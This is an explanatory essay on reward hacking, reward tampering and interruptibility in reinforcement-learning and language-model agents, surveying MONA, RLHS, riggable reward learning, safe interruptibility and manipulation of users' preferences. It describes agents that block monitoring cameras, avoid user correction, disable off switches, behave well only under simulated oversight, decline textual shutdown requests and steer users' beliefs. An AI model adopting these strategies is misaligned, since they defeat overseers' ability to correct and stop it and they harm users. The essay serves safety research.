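Trivial tests are correct too, so it isn't obvious why the MONA agent avoided them. Daniel Filan raised this with David Lindner, one of MONA's authors, in an interview for the podcast AXRP in June 2025. Lindner thought that the scoring model probably also gave somewhat higher scores to thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The researchers had not tried a score that measured correctness alone. MONA's success here may therefore depend on an overseer that scores the preparatory step slightly lower than the alternatives. The ordinary agent still wrote trivial tests under the same scoring model, because the later reward outweighed the difference in score.

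**Loan decisions.** The agent summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality, which perfectly predicted the rewarded decision in this invented dataset. The ordinary agent's decisions came to depend on nationality even though the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The MONA agent's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as an agent can without that information.

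In the blocked-camera task, the agent moved around a small grid, earning 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and losing 0.01 per move. The designers wanted it to push in one box, and a camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. The agent could push in two by first blocking the camera with a box. Suppose the intended route takes 5 moves and the hack takes 15. The returns are then 0.95 and 1.85, so an agent that plans far enough ahead chooses the hack. In the experiment, agents with a short horizon pushed in one box, while those with a long horizon blocked the camera. When the researchers made the camera harder to block, hacking appeared only at longer horizons.

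When the researchers added random errors to the overseer's approval, agents needed to look further ahead to do the task well, but the horizon they needed was still too short for the hack. Lindner told Filan that the noise did much less damage than he had expected, though he also called random noise a fairly harmless kind of error. An overseer who consistently favours the steps that prepare a hack would be more dangerous, and the experiment did not include one.

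Farquhar and colleagues repeated the camera task with a neural network trained by PPO. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from their released data. The ordinary agent hacked 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time, while the MONA agent hacked 0.0% of the time and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath did not retrain these agents, so this confirms the published result but does not independently replicate it. In another run, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always hacked, and training it with MONA made it stop. This shows that MONA can remove a hack the agent has already learned, as well as keep an agent from discovering one.

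Ordinary training did not produce lasting multi-step hacking in a fourth environment, where two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Farquhar and colleagues expected the agents to learn to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but eventually returned to competitive bidding, as they did under MONA. The researchers suspect problems with the training set-up and treat the result as inconclusive.

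### When the consequences bring the hack back

Farquhar and colleagues describe RLHS as a proposal to counter flattery, a single-step hack, and argue that hindsight feedback makes multi-step hacks possible again. For future superhuman systems, they consider it safer to use foresight approval and deal with single-step hacks by other means.

Their evidence is a variant of the loan experiment. A frozen model read the agent's summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later steps, but it soon learned to write summaries that swayed the frozen model, and the decisions again depended on nationality.

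The simulated customer in RLHS has much the same role as the frozen model. It reads the chatbot's answer and acts on it, and the result determines the chatbot's score. The chatbot can therefore affect its score by influencing the customer's decision, even if it can't affect the simulated facts.

But the two experiments differ in what they reward at the end. In the loan task, the final reward favoured decisions based on nationality, which was the fault the researchers wanted to avoid, and no rater examined the result. In the shop, the final judgement reflected what the customer needed. Influence over the customer's decision is harmless there because the chatbot gains most by leading the customer to a suitable product. Hindsight reinforces whatever the final judgement rewards, so hindsight helps when the judge can recognise a bad outcome. A rater can easily recognise that a television lacks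 a feature, but a rater who saw only a simulated profit that depended on well-hidden fraud would reward the steps that led to it.

Neither paper tests the other's method on its own tasks. The test-writing task would suit a comparison, because the result depends on what the simulation shows the rater. A rater who saw only that the program had passed its tests would approve of trivial tests. If the simulation also showed the program failing in use, the rater would probably reject them.

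### How much of the future approval may contain

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval from the safest to the least safe.

| How the overseer arrives at approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how the overseer would finish the task from here | Rejects plans that the overseer could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | Rejects plans that the overseer does not understand |
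| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward and not mention that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task in a simulator | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| Waits for the real result | Amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning |

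RLHS comes closest to finishing the task in a simulator, with a simulated user in place of the overseer. The camera experiment is also close to this approach. Its approval came from the value function of a policy that always pushed in one box, which gives the average result of letting that policy finish the task. This worked because that policy would never exploit a blocked camera. The frozen loan model failed because the agent could lead it to complete the hack. Outcome information is therefore less dangerous when whoever finishes the task is very unlikely to complete the hack, even unknowingly.

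An overseer who relies only on foresight can also approve a hack. Richard Ngo argued in a 2020 post, *Arguments Against Myopic Training*, that overseers can be fooled by the future they imagine. Filan raised Ngo's example with Lindner. An AI writes the first paragraph of a book, and the overseer approves because the finished book would sell well, without realising that it would be propaganda for AI.

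Filan concluded that an overseer is most dangerous when they foresee that an action will lead to a high reward but not the harm behind it, because they will then approve the hack. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward has no reason to approve the action, and one who foresees both the reward and the harm will disapprove. Lindner agreed that a prediction market could fail in this way, because some traders would work out that the reward was coming, but he thought it unlikely for a person who has to imagine the path to the reward. Filan countered that if an AI sets up a company or another program to pursue a goal, the overseer can be confident that the goal will be met without knowing how.

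Real overseers will often be learned models, and Heath made a first attempt to test one in the camera task. Two classifiers estimated the probabilities that a step belonged to intended behaviour and to a hack, and the difference served as approval. The best agent never hacked but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes its failures to too little training, since it trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that can barely push a box is unlikely to discover a hack that requires several boxes, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that the learned overseer prevents it. The classifiers also learned from labelled examples of the hack, whereas MONA is meant for cases in which nobody knows what the hack looks like.

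### Flattery takes only one step

MONA offers no protection when a single answer can deceive the rater. Lindner told Filan that RLHF as developers usually practise it is almost MONA already, because it optimises one response at a time. Training this way can go badly wrong, as it did with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses to illustrate sycophancy. It also went wrong in the RLHS experiment, where the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, a form of foresight approval, left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing.

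Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit and recommend combining MONA with better oversight, for instance by giving raters AI assistance. They argue that single-step hacks are easier to detect because the agent has fewer ways to deceive in one step and less opportunity to reach situations that people don't understand. In their test-writing task, for example, some agents wrote programs that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. These programs were long, so a penalty on length discouraged them.

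That remedy depends on the size of a step. Lindner advises choosing the largest step in which the model could not do catastrophic or irreversible harm. An overseer might rate a research agent's approach after an hour instead of its results after a day. Longer steps give the agent more freedom to find good solutions, but also more room for a hack within one step.

A commenter on the blog post asked whether the agent would learn actions that impress its judges but achieve nothing. One of the authors replied that an agent that was still fairly weak would probably just be inefficient. It might click the wrong link while booking a restaurant, and the overseer, seeing the history, would then approve of going back. The author also suggested showing the overseer the immediate result of each click. This adds one step of hindsight, so designers of such agents have to decide how much of the outcome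 to show the overseer.

### Good plans that look bad

Foresight approval also discourages good actions whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues write that an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to find a move like Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a mistake and later considered it brilliant.

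According to one theorem in the paper, the MONA agent is optimal if the overseer's approval equals the value function of the best possible policy. According to a second, if the approval equals the value function of a merely competent expert, the agent earns at least as much reward as the expert, because it chooses the best action at every step by the expert's own evaluation. The agent can therefore surpass the overseer, by an amount that depends on how much better the overseer is at judging actions than at thinking of them. Lindner expects this gap to be large in research, where he often approves of proposals he would not have come up with.

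Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted that Move 37 was a good example. Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, so a panel of experts might have approved of it. Some opening moves discovered by AI would be harder cases, because people understood them only after playing on for about ten moves. Filan proposed training a Go program with a strong amateur's evaluations as the approval signal, then measuring how far it surpassed the amateur. This would show how much performance MONA gives up. The three published experiments can't show this, because each contained a flaw in the reward that made ordinary training worse.

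Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they thought developers could still notice most reward hacking and correct the reward. They expected that approach to fail with more capable agents, since an agent can learn to evade a monitor it is trained against. An agent trained with MONA would gain nothing from hiding a future step unless hiding it looked useful to the overseer.

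### Judging a decision by its result

Evaluating a decision after seeing its outcome introduces an error that evaluating it beforehand avoids. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey gave students descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles. The students knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, and also the outcome. They rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the outcome was good. Those who were asked said the outcome should not count, but it still influenced their ratings.

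In these studies, the result contained no new evidence about the quality of the decision, but in the RLHS shop the chatbot has product information that the rater lacks. When a television turns out to lack 8K, the rater learns that the chatbot's claim was false. Paying attention to the outcome is reasonable there, but it becomes a bias when the chatbot gave the best advice possible with the information available and the customer was unlucky.

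AI raters have a similar weakness. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), a comparison of AI judges, lists "fallacy oversight" among known biases, meaning that a judge may ignore faulty reasoning and consider only whether the final result is correct. A chatbot that guessed correctly could score as high as one that had checked the facts.

If luck affects good and bad advice equally, it mostly adds noise, which more comparisons will average out. Rare disasters are a more serious problem. Suppose a chatbot can recommend a safe investment that returns 0 or a risky one that gains 1 in 90% of cases and loses 100 in the other 10%, for an average loss of 9.1. If the rater sees one simulated outcome of each, the risky investment looks better 90% of the time. Even a rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model, which gives large differences more weight, would prefer it about 66% of the time.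 A reward model trained on these comparisons would favour the risky advice, and more comparisons would not correct this.

This did not arise in the shopping test, where a product either met the requirement or did not. For advice with uncertain results, the simulator could show the rater many outcomes at once. With 20 simulated outcomes of the risky investment, the rater would see at least one loss 88% of the time. If the chance of a loss were one in 10,000, the rater would see one only about 0.2% of the time. The developer would then need a simulator that deliberately searched for rare losses, or a rater who already knew about the risk.

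## Two gridworlds in which the agent can affect the goal it is judged by

In the RLHS shop, the chatbot could influence what a simulated customer bought, but not what the customer needed. Some agents can also affect the goal they are judged by. Two groups of researchers studied such agents in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time.

### A child who asks for career advice

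In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) consider an agent that learns its goal while pursuing it. Their example is a child who doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor and settles the question by asking a parent. The banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1, because the example assumes that rewards are easier to get in banking. The parent's answer determines which function scores the child's whole history, including everything before the question.

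A child who simply maximises the final score is better off hearing "banker", whichever career is right. Whether the child can do anything about this depends on what the parents would say:

| What the child knows beforehand | Type of learning process | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | Uninfluenceable | None |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | Can change the answer, but not the odds |
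| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable | Decides the career |

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent cannot change. Its actions can reveal those facts, but they cannot alter what follows from them. Formally, the probability of a reward function R after a complete history h must have the form

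P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The designer fixes P(R | μ) in advance, so the history matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in.

Unriggability is a weaker condition, which requires only that no policy changes the average reward function the agent expects to end up with. If each parent's answer is a coin toss, the average is half the banker function plus half the doctor function, whichever parent the child asks. The process is riggable if the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, because the child can then choose the reward function by choosing which parent to ask.

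Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the coin-toss case shows that an unriggable process can still be influenceable. If the tosses come out so that the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, the child becomes a banker after asking the mother and a doctor after asking the father. The facts alone therefore do not determine the right career.

### What the agent does on the board

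In the gridworld version, money lies one square north of the agent's starting point and a stethoscope one square south. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. The banker function gives 10 for reaching the money, the doctor function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 for every move. If the agent asks neither parent, an equal mix of the two functions determines its score. The researchers treated the mother's answer as the correct one and trained the agents with Q-learning, 1,000 times for each case.

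| What the parents say | What the agent learns to do | Score it expects | Score by the mother's answer | Score of the remedy described below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin tosses | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

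In the first case, the agent can predict the mother's answer, but its reward function changes only once it hears that answer. It therefore walks to her and back before collecting the money. This takes five moves and earns it 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. Going straight to the money would have taken one move and earned 9.9 under the banker function.

When both parents would say doctor, the agent gets a higher reward by not asking them. If it asks the father, the nearer parent, and then fetches the stethoscope, its reward is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If it asks nobody and takes the money, the mixed function gives it half of 10, minus 0.1 for the move, or 4.9. Under the doctor function, which both parents would have chosen, taking the money gives no reward, and the penalty for the move leaves the agent with −0.1.

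With coin tosses, the agent goes to the father because he is closer. It expects to score 5.2, the average of 9.7 and 0.7, compared with 5.0 for asking the mother. But the parents disagree half the time, and the agent then collects the wrong object and scores −0.3. Its true average is 0.25 × 9.7 + 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.5 × (−0.3) = 2.45. If the parents always agreed, the agent's true average would be 5.2, and asking the father would be the right choice.

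### Losing reward for certain

In the first case, the detour scores 0.4 less than taking the money directly under both the banker and doctor reward functions. The doctor function gives no reward for the money, but it penalizes every move. Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy sacrifices reward with certainty if another policy is guaranteed to do better under every reward function the agent might learn.

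They proved that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes such a sacrifice if it maximises its expected score. They also proved that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions leads the agent to make one. A relabelling here replaces each reward function with another, in a way that preserves mixtures, and leaves the rest of the learning process unchanged.

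The simplest version of the career example has no board. The child asks one parent, and then the banker function gives 10 and the doctor function gives 1, whatever else happened. A child who knows that the mother will say banker can rig the outcome by asking her, but loses nothing by it. If both functions instead give 1 less whenever the child asks the mother, asking her gives 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father gives 1, so the child still asks her. But each function, taken by itself, would give 1 more for asking the father.

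If a riggable agent wastes nothing, it is therefore because of the particular rewards in its task. The theorem guarantees that some rewards would make the agent wasteful, but not that a designer is likely to choose them.

### An unriggable process that the agent still manipulates

Unriggable learning rules out certain losses but not manipulation. In another example from the same paper, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as White or Black, and the agent earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the colours, so that it earns 1 if its opponent wins. The process is still unriggable, because the chance that the reward will depend on a win for White is one half with or without the swap.

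After a swap, however, the agent earns its reward when its own side loses. Suppose it would win half its games by trying but could lose nearly all of them on purpose. Swapping and then losing deliberately raises its expected reward from 0.5 to almost 1, so the designers get an agent that tries to lose.

Armstrong and colleagues also proved a partial converse. For every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one over a suitable set of environments that leads to the same best behaviour. But the equivalent process may make little sense as a description of what anyone wants. For the coin-toss parents, it uses reward functions that neither parent gave as an answer. When the parents would disagree, it uses an equal mix of the banker and doctor functions. When both would say banker, it uses 1.5 times the banker function minus half the doctor function, so reaching the stethoscope counts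 against the child.

### Asking what the answer would have been

The paper's remedy works for any reward-learning process. It is easiest to see with three instructions that designers might give a new agent:

- "Maximise the reward written in this envelope an hour ago." The agent cannot change the past, so this is uninfluenceable.
- "Maximise the reward that someone will write in this envelope in an hour." The agent can write its own reward, so this is highly riggable.
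- "Maximise the reward that someone would have written in an hour if we had not turned you on." This is uninfluenceable again. The agent can still write in the envelope, but its own message is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

In general, the designer chooses a default policy, and the agent pursues the reward function that the learning process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy. On the board, the default is to walk east to the mother. The agent with this counterfactual goal goes straight to the money when it knows she would say banker, and straight to the stethoscope when it knows she would say doctor. When it doesn't know, it goes to ask her, even though the father is closer. These choices produced the scores in the last column of the table.

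To use the remedy, designers must first choose a default policy whose outcome they would endorse and define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a program. More importantly, Armstrong and colleagues write that if people can modify a learning process at run time, it will almost certainly be riggable. People decide on a modification partly because of what they see the agent do, so the agent's behaviour affects which goal it ends up with. An uninfluenceable process avoids this by ruling out unplanned changes, including ones that would correct a mistake. The paper leaves open whether a process could be almost unriggable and still easy to modify.

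People's preferences may change even without the agent's influence, so *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) calls a reward uninfluenceable if, under every policy, those preferences develop as they naturally would.

### Rocks and diamonds

Designers often do want to correct a reward function after the agent has started work. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, built such a correction into a gridworld where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step, it receives

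R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each weight θ is either +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds and no rocks, but they start the agent with the weights reversed. If the agent crosses the square where the user stands, the user corrects both weights. The agent can also flip either weight itself by stepping on a square that controls it.

An ordinary reinforcement learner sets both weights to +1 and collects everything. It earns 3 per step with one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, but the result is worth 1 − 2 = −1 by the designers' intended weights.

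Everitt and colleagues trace the standard remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked on agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. At each step, the agent evaluates its plans for the whole future with its current reward function. An ordinary agent at step k maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; θₜ) over future steps t, where Sₜ is the state and θₜ the weights at step t. An agent that uses its current reward function maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; θₖ) instead. Flipping a weight no longer helps, because under the initial weights the two rocks alone are worth 2 per step and the rocks and the diamond together only 1, whatever the agent does to the weights later.

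This makes the agent's objective time-inconsistent, meaning that the agent may later work against its own earlier plan. It might push rocks into the goal area, then push them out again after the user corrects it. Designers can handle this in two ways, with opposite results.

**Taking the replacement into account.** The agent predicts that its later actions will follow whatever reward function is in force by then. If it passes the user, it will later collect the diamond, which is worth −1 per step under its current function. If it avoids the user, it will collect two rocks, worth 2 per step. Because avoiding the user gains it 3 more per step, even a long detour can be worthwhile. This agent leaves the weights alone, keeps away from the user and gathers rocks.

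If the agent ignores the replacement, it plans as if its current function would determine all its future actions. The user's correction then doesn't affect how it compares plans, so it has no reason to avoid the user or flip a weight. It passes the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds as intended.

The second agent does well here partly because of the layout. It has no reason to seek out the user either, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would keep collecting rocks.

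### What the results assume and what each design gives up

Everitt and colleagues state three assumptions behind these results:

- **The reward function is private.** It affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.
- **The reward depends on the state of the world,** not on which reward function is in force.
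- **The reward function carries no information about how the world will develop.** Otherwise, an agent might alter its function just to learn something from the user's reaction.

The agent that ignores replacement needs only the first two conditions, since it plans as if it would never see its later reward functions. The researchers accept that real systems may not fully meet the conditions, but stating them lets designers check each case.

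An agent that takes into account that its reward function may be replaced will protect a good function from accidents and tampering, but it will also protect a bad one from correction. An agent that ignores this possibility leaves people free to correct the function, but it doesn't guard against accidental changes or prepare for planned ones. For example, if its designers have announced that it will be rewarded for diamonds starting tomorrow, it will still spend today bringing in rocks.

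Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) had proved similar results in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it set its utility function, the measure of what it values, to a constant 1. An agent that judges each future moment by the utility function it has at that moment will use the bug. In the worst case, it then cares only about staying switched on to keep getting that score. An agent that judges the future by its current function and foresees its own later behaviour will not use the bug, because doing so would make it play worse chess.

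But that foresight may also lead the agent to switch off its own learning if further learning would change its utility function, and its exploration if exploring lowers its expected score. An agent without this foresight is indifferent to modifying itself, so it may damage itself by accident.

Uninfluenceable learning is a third option for rocks and diamonds, in which the agent treats the user's correction as evidence of what the user wanted all along. The agent then visits the user as early as possible and can plan for several possible goals in the meantime. However, the designer has to specify how the user's behaviour relates to the user's wishes, and if that specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. The agent might also search for evidence too aggressively, for instance by interrogating the user. The counterfactual remedy does not need this specification,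 but an agent that uses it may disregard a real correction that the user would not have made under the default policy.

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining two of these designs. The agent would learn its goal by an uninfluenceable process but ignore the possibility that people might replace that process. If the learning went wrong, people could change the process, and the agent would have no reason to stop them. This partly addresses the problem of modification at run time, although Everitt and colleagues give only a theoretical argument for it.

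### A test of judging by current goals

The idea of judging by current goals had little practical use in deep reinforcement learning until *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) used it to filter the agent's experience. When a new record contains a surprising reward, the program trains one copy of the agent with the record and another without it, then scores both policies with the agent's current reward model and value estimates. The record enters the replay buffer only if including it doesn't lower the score.

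One test was a version of rocks and diamonds in which a diamond in the goal area earns 1 per step and a rock loses 1, but a switch makes each rock appear to earn 10. The ordinary learner exploited the switch. The filtered agent rejected records that would have led it to push rocks. In all seven tasks, with ten runs each, it performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

The method needs early training data that contains no reward hacking. In a box-moving task, an agent without such data hacked as much as the ordinary learner, while 300 steps of early training were enough in every run. The filter slowed training by a factor of 1.8 to 4.2 on the simulated robot tasks. In five of the seven tasks, freezing the early reward model worked as well as the filter. Freezing failed where that model contained errors, as in a task where the agent learned to take a forbidden shortcut.

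In this test, the initial reward function was right and the change was wrong, whereas the version by Everitt and colleagues starts with a wrong function that the user then corrects. If the filter were applied there, an agent trained to value rocks would reject the records meant to teach it to collect diamonds. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated start can entrench bad preferences. PEBBLE's relabelling has the opposite weakness, since it accepts every new reward model, even a wrong one.

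### Interruptions and the learning rule

To make an agent ignore outside changes, a designer has to find a learning algorithm that produces this behaviour. The clearest results concern interruptions, in which a person temporarily takes control of the agent's actions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it in. If a shutdown earns nothing, going outside is worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns from the interruptions as if they were part of its task and stays indoors.

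Deleting the interrupted attempts from the training data would probably introduce its own bias, as happened when Cursor discarded Composer's broken tool calls. Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy, so the agent acts as if it had chosen the imposed actions. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite learning from interrupted experience, it eventually learns the policy that would be best if no one ever interrupted it again.

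Q-learning meets this condition and Sarsa, another temporal-difference method, does not. They differ in the target towards which they move an action's value:

Q-learning: r + γ · (value of the best action in the next state)

Sarsa: r + γ · (value of the action the agent actually takes in the next state)

In a small example of this effect from the paper, an agent can stay in a safe place and earn 0.9 per step, or move to a better place and earn 1 per step. In the better place, a person can interrupt it, forcing a step that earns nothing and leads back to the start. With γ = 0.5 and no interruptions, staying is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8 and moving is worth 2.

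Once the agent has moved, its best action is worth 2 and the forced step is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. Q-learning uses the best action and values the move at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, however often the person intervenes. If the person intervenes half the time, Sarsa averages the two actions and values the move at 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75 or less. That is below the 1.8 for staying where nobody can interrupt it, so Sarsa learns to stay.

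A small change to Sarsa, called Safe Sarsa, fixes this. When someone interrupts the agent, Safe Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy in its update, instead of the forced action. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Safe Sarsa learns the same policy as Q-learning in the limit.

The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which constant interruptions could prevent. The agent therefore obeys interruptions with a probability that rises slowly towards 1. One permitted schedule is 1 − c/log t after t steps, with c between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the agent would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. With a smaller c, it ignores fewer interruptions but explores more slowly. The guarantee covers only what the agent eventually learns, so interruptions can still bias its behaviour earlier in training.

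Orseau and Armstrong also showed that a weaker form of safe interruptibility is possible for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies several learning agents, where interruptions may change the policy they learn jointly.

### Ignoring the off switch, and ignoring the whisky

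Q-learning and Sarsa differ in whether the learning target includes the effect of future interference. The difference had seemed to arise because Q-learning is off-policy and Sarsa is on-policy, but Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that this explanation is wrong. Their "virtual Sarsa" makes the same change as Safe Sarsa and is still on-policy, yet it ignores interruptions as Q-learning does.

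The experiments compared four methods in two small gridworlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to the goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but afterwards many of its moves are random.

| Method | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
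| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

No method behaved well in both gridworlds. A method that ignores interference with its actions leaves the off switch alone, but it also ignores the damage it does to itself. Designers can get good behavior in both gridworlds by presenting the drunken moves to the agent as part of the world and only the supervisor's actions as interference. The result for virtual Sarsa is less stable than it appears in the table, because individual runs switched between leaving the off switch alone and disabling it.

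Evolution strategies try many policies and keep those that earn the most total reward, without estimating the value of individual actions. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether methods that search directly for a policy could easily be made safely interruptible. The table shows that evolution strategies, at least, are not safely interruptible by default.

In another test, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy before letting it do a real task, and aborted the task if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the reward. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which was to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both and lost 3 points each time the supervisor aborted the real task. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning is preferable here, despite its lower reward, because its behaviour makes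 the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

### Stopping language-model agents

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility more strictly than the 2016 definition does, as the ability of human operators to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. It recommends building these mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, much as Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions override the agent's choice of action. Reversal is a harder requirement, because whoever controls the agent's surroundings also has to undo what the agent has already done.

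A shutdown request can also arrive as text that the agent must read and act on. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests this by inserting such a request into an agent's context mid-task, in six scenarios modelled on real interruptions. The reasons agents gave for not complying included the priority of the task and doubts about the authority behind the request. The first resembles the warehouse robot's problem, because an agent that is shut down loses its reward for the task. The second has no counterpart in the gridworlds, where the agent never has to judge whether the person at the switch is entitled to use it.

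Orseau and Armstrong left another problem open. If an operator announces that the agent will stop at 2 a.m. every night, the agent should accept the interruption but also leave its work in a state that can safely wait until morning. An agent that plans as if no one will ever interrupt it has no reason to prepare its work this way.

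## Changing users: which of a person's judgements should count

The gridworld agents could affect their own goal by flipping a switch or choosing which parent to ask. An AI assistant can do so by changing its user. Suppose Alice asks an assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant has soothed her worries about her health in the meantime, it has partly caused the new request. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use this example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* to ask which version of a person an AI system should try to satisfy.

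### Bob and the conspiracy videos

A Markov decision process, the standard description of a reinforcement learning task, has one reward function. Carroll and colleagues' dynamic reward Markov decision process has a separate reward function for each cognitive state θ the person can be in. The cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person rates the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change this state.

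In the main example, the system can show Bob a conspiracy video at each step or do nothing. A video makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and a step without one turns him back. Each version of Bob has an opinion about both actions:

| | Do nothing | Show a video |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Let aₜ be the system's action at step t, θₜ Bob's cognitive state at that step, and H the number of steps. A designer could score the whole sequence in at least three ways:

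Initial judgement: Σ R(aₜ; θ₀)

Moment-by-moment judgement: Σ R(aₜ; θₜ)

Final judgement: Σ R(aₜ; θ_H)

If Bob starts out in his original state, ten steps give these totals:

| Judgement | Never show videos | Always show videos | Shortest horizon at which showing wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 100 | −1,000 | None |
| Moment by moment | 100 | 800 | 3 steps |
| Final | 100 | 1,000 | 1 step |

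Under the moment-by-moment judgement, the first video gives a reward of −100 and each later one gives 100, so always showing videos gives a total of 100H − 200. Doing nothing gives a total of 10H, which is less when H is 3 or more.

If Bob's final judgement counts, the system needs only one video to get a high score. By the time Bob rates the video, he has become a conspiracy theorist and gives it 100, whereas the original Bob would have given 10 for being left alone. The process is riggable because the system chooses which version of Bob gives the rating.

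A defender of the moment-by-moment judgement could reply that, if these numbers are right, Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist. That conclusion assumes that a point from the original Bob is worth as much as a point from the converted Bob. The original Bob could protect himself by rating videos at −10,000, and the converted Bob could then raise his own ratings in response, and so on without end.

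Another example in the paper shows why this assumption matters. A person initially rates inaction 5 and being influenced 0. After being influenced, they rate them 25 and 20. Over two steps, influencing the person and then doing nothing earns 0 + 25 = 25, while doing nothing twice earns 5 + 5 = 10. The system therefore influences the person, even though the person prefers inaction both before and after being influenced.

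### The case for judging afterwards

People who favour retrospective judgement argue that a person's wants and evaluations generally improve with time, so the last evaluation is the best. RLHS similarly relies on later judgements being better when it lets a rater see how a purchase turned out. Carroll and colleagues also cite Paul and Sunstein's argument that a nudge, which is an attempt by an institution to steer people's choices, is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they themselves judge afterwards.

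Carroll and colleagues object that this ignores how the later judgement came about. Scoring by Bob's final judgement gives no weight to what he thought before the videos, so the system gets the same reward whether he changed his mind through reflection or manipulation. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew raised a similar objection to Paul and Sunstein's test and proposed a stricter test, in which people must approve of a nudge both before and after it.

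Carroll and colleagues think that a change in a person's beliefs alone should generally not count as a change in the reward function. But existing methods for learning rewards from feedback do not separate a person's preferences from their beliefs and moods.

They also compare ordinary RLHF to the final judgement, because a rater usually reads a whole answer before scoring it. By then, any flattery, authoritative tone or convenient omission has already had its effect. They admit that it is a stretch to treat each new word as a change in the rater's preferences.

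A second example with the same numbers makes it harder to reject the later judgement altogether. Diana is tired, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes until she has started. Once energised, she wants the nudges, even for times when she will be tired again. Many people would accept the energised Diana's judgement but prefer the original Bob's. No rule based only on the states, actions and scores can do both, because the two cases are mathematically identical. A designer could add more information about each case, but would then have to decide why one influence is acceptable and the other is not.

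### What the first judgement locks in

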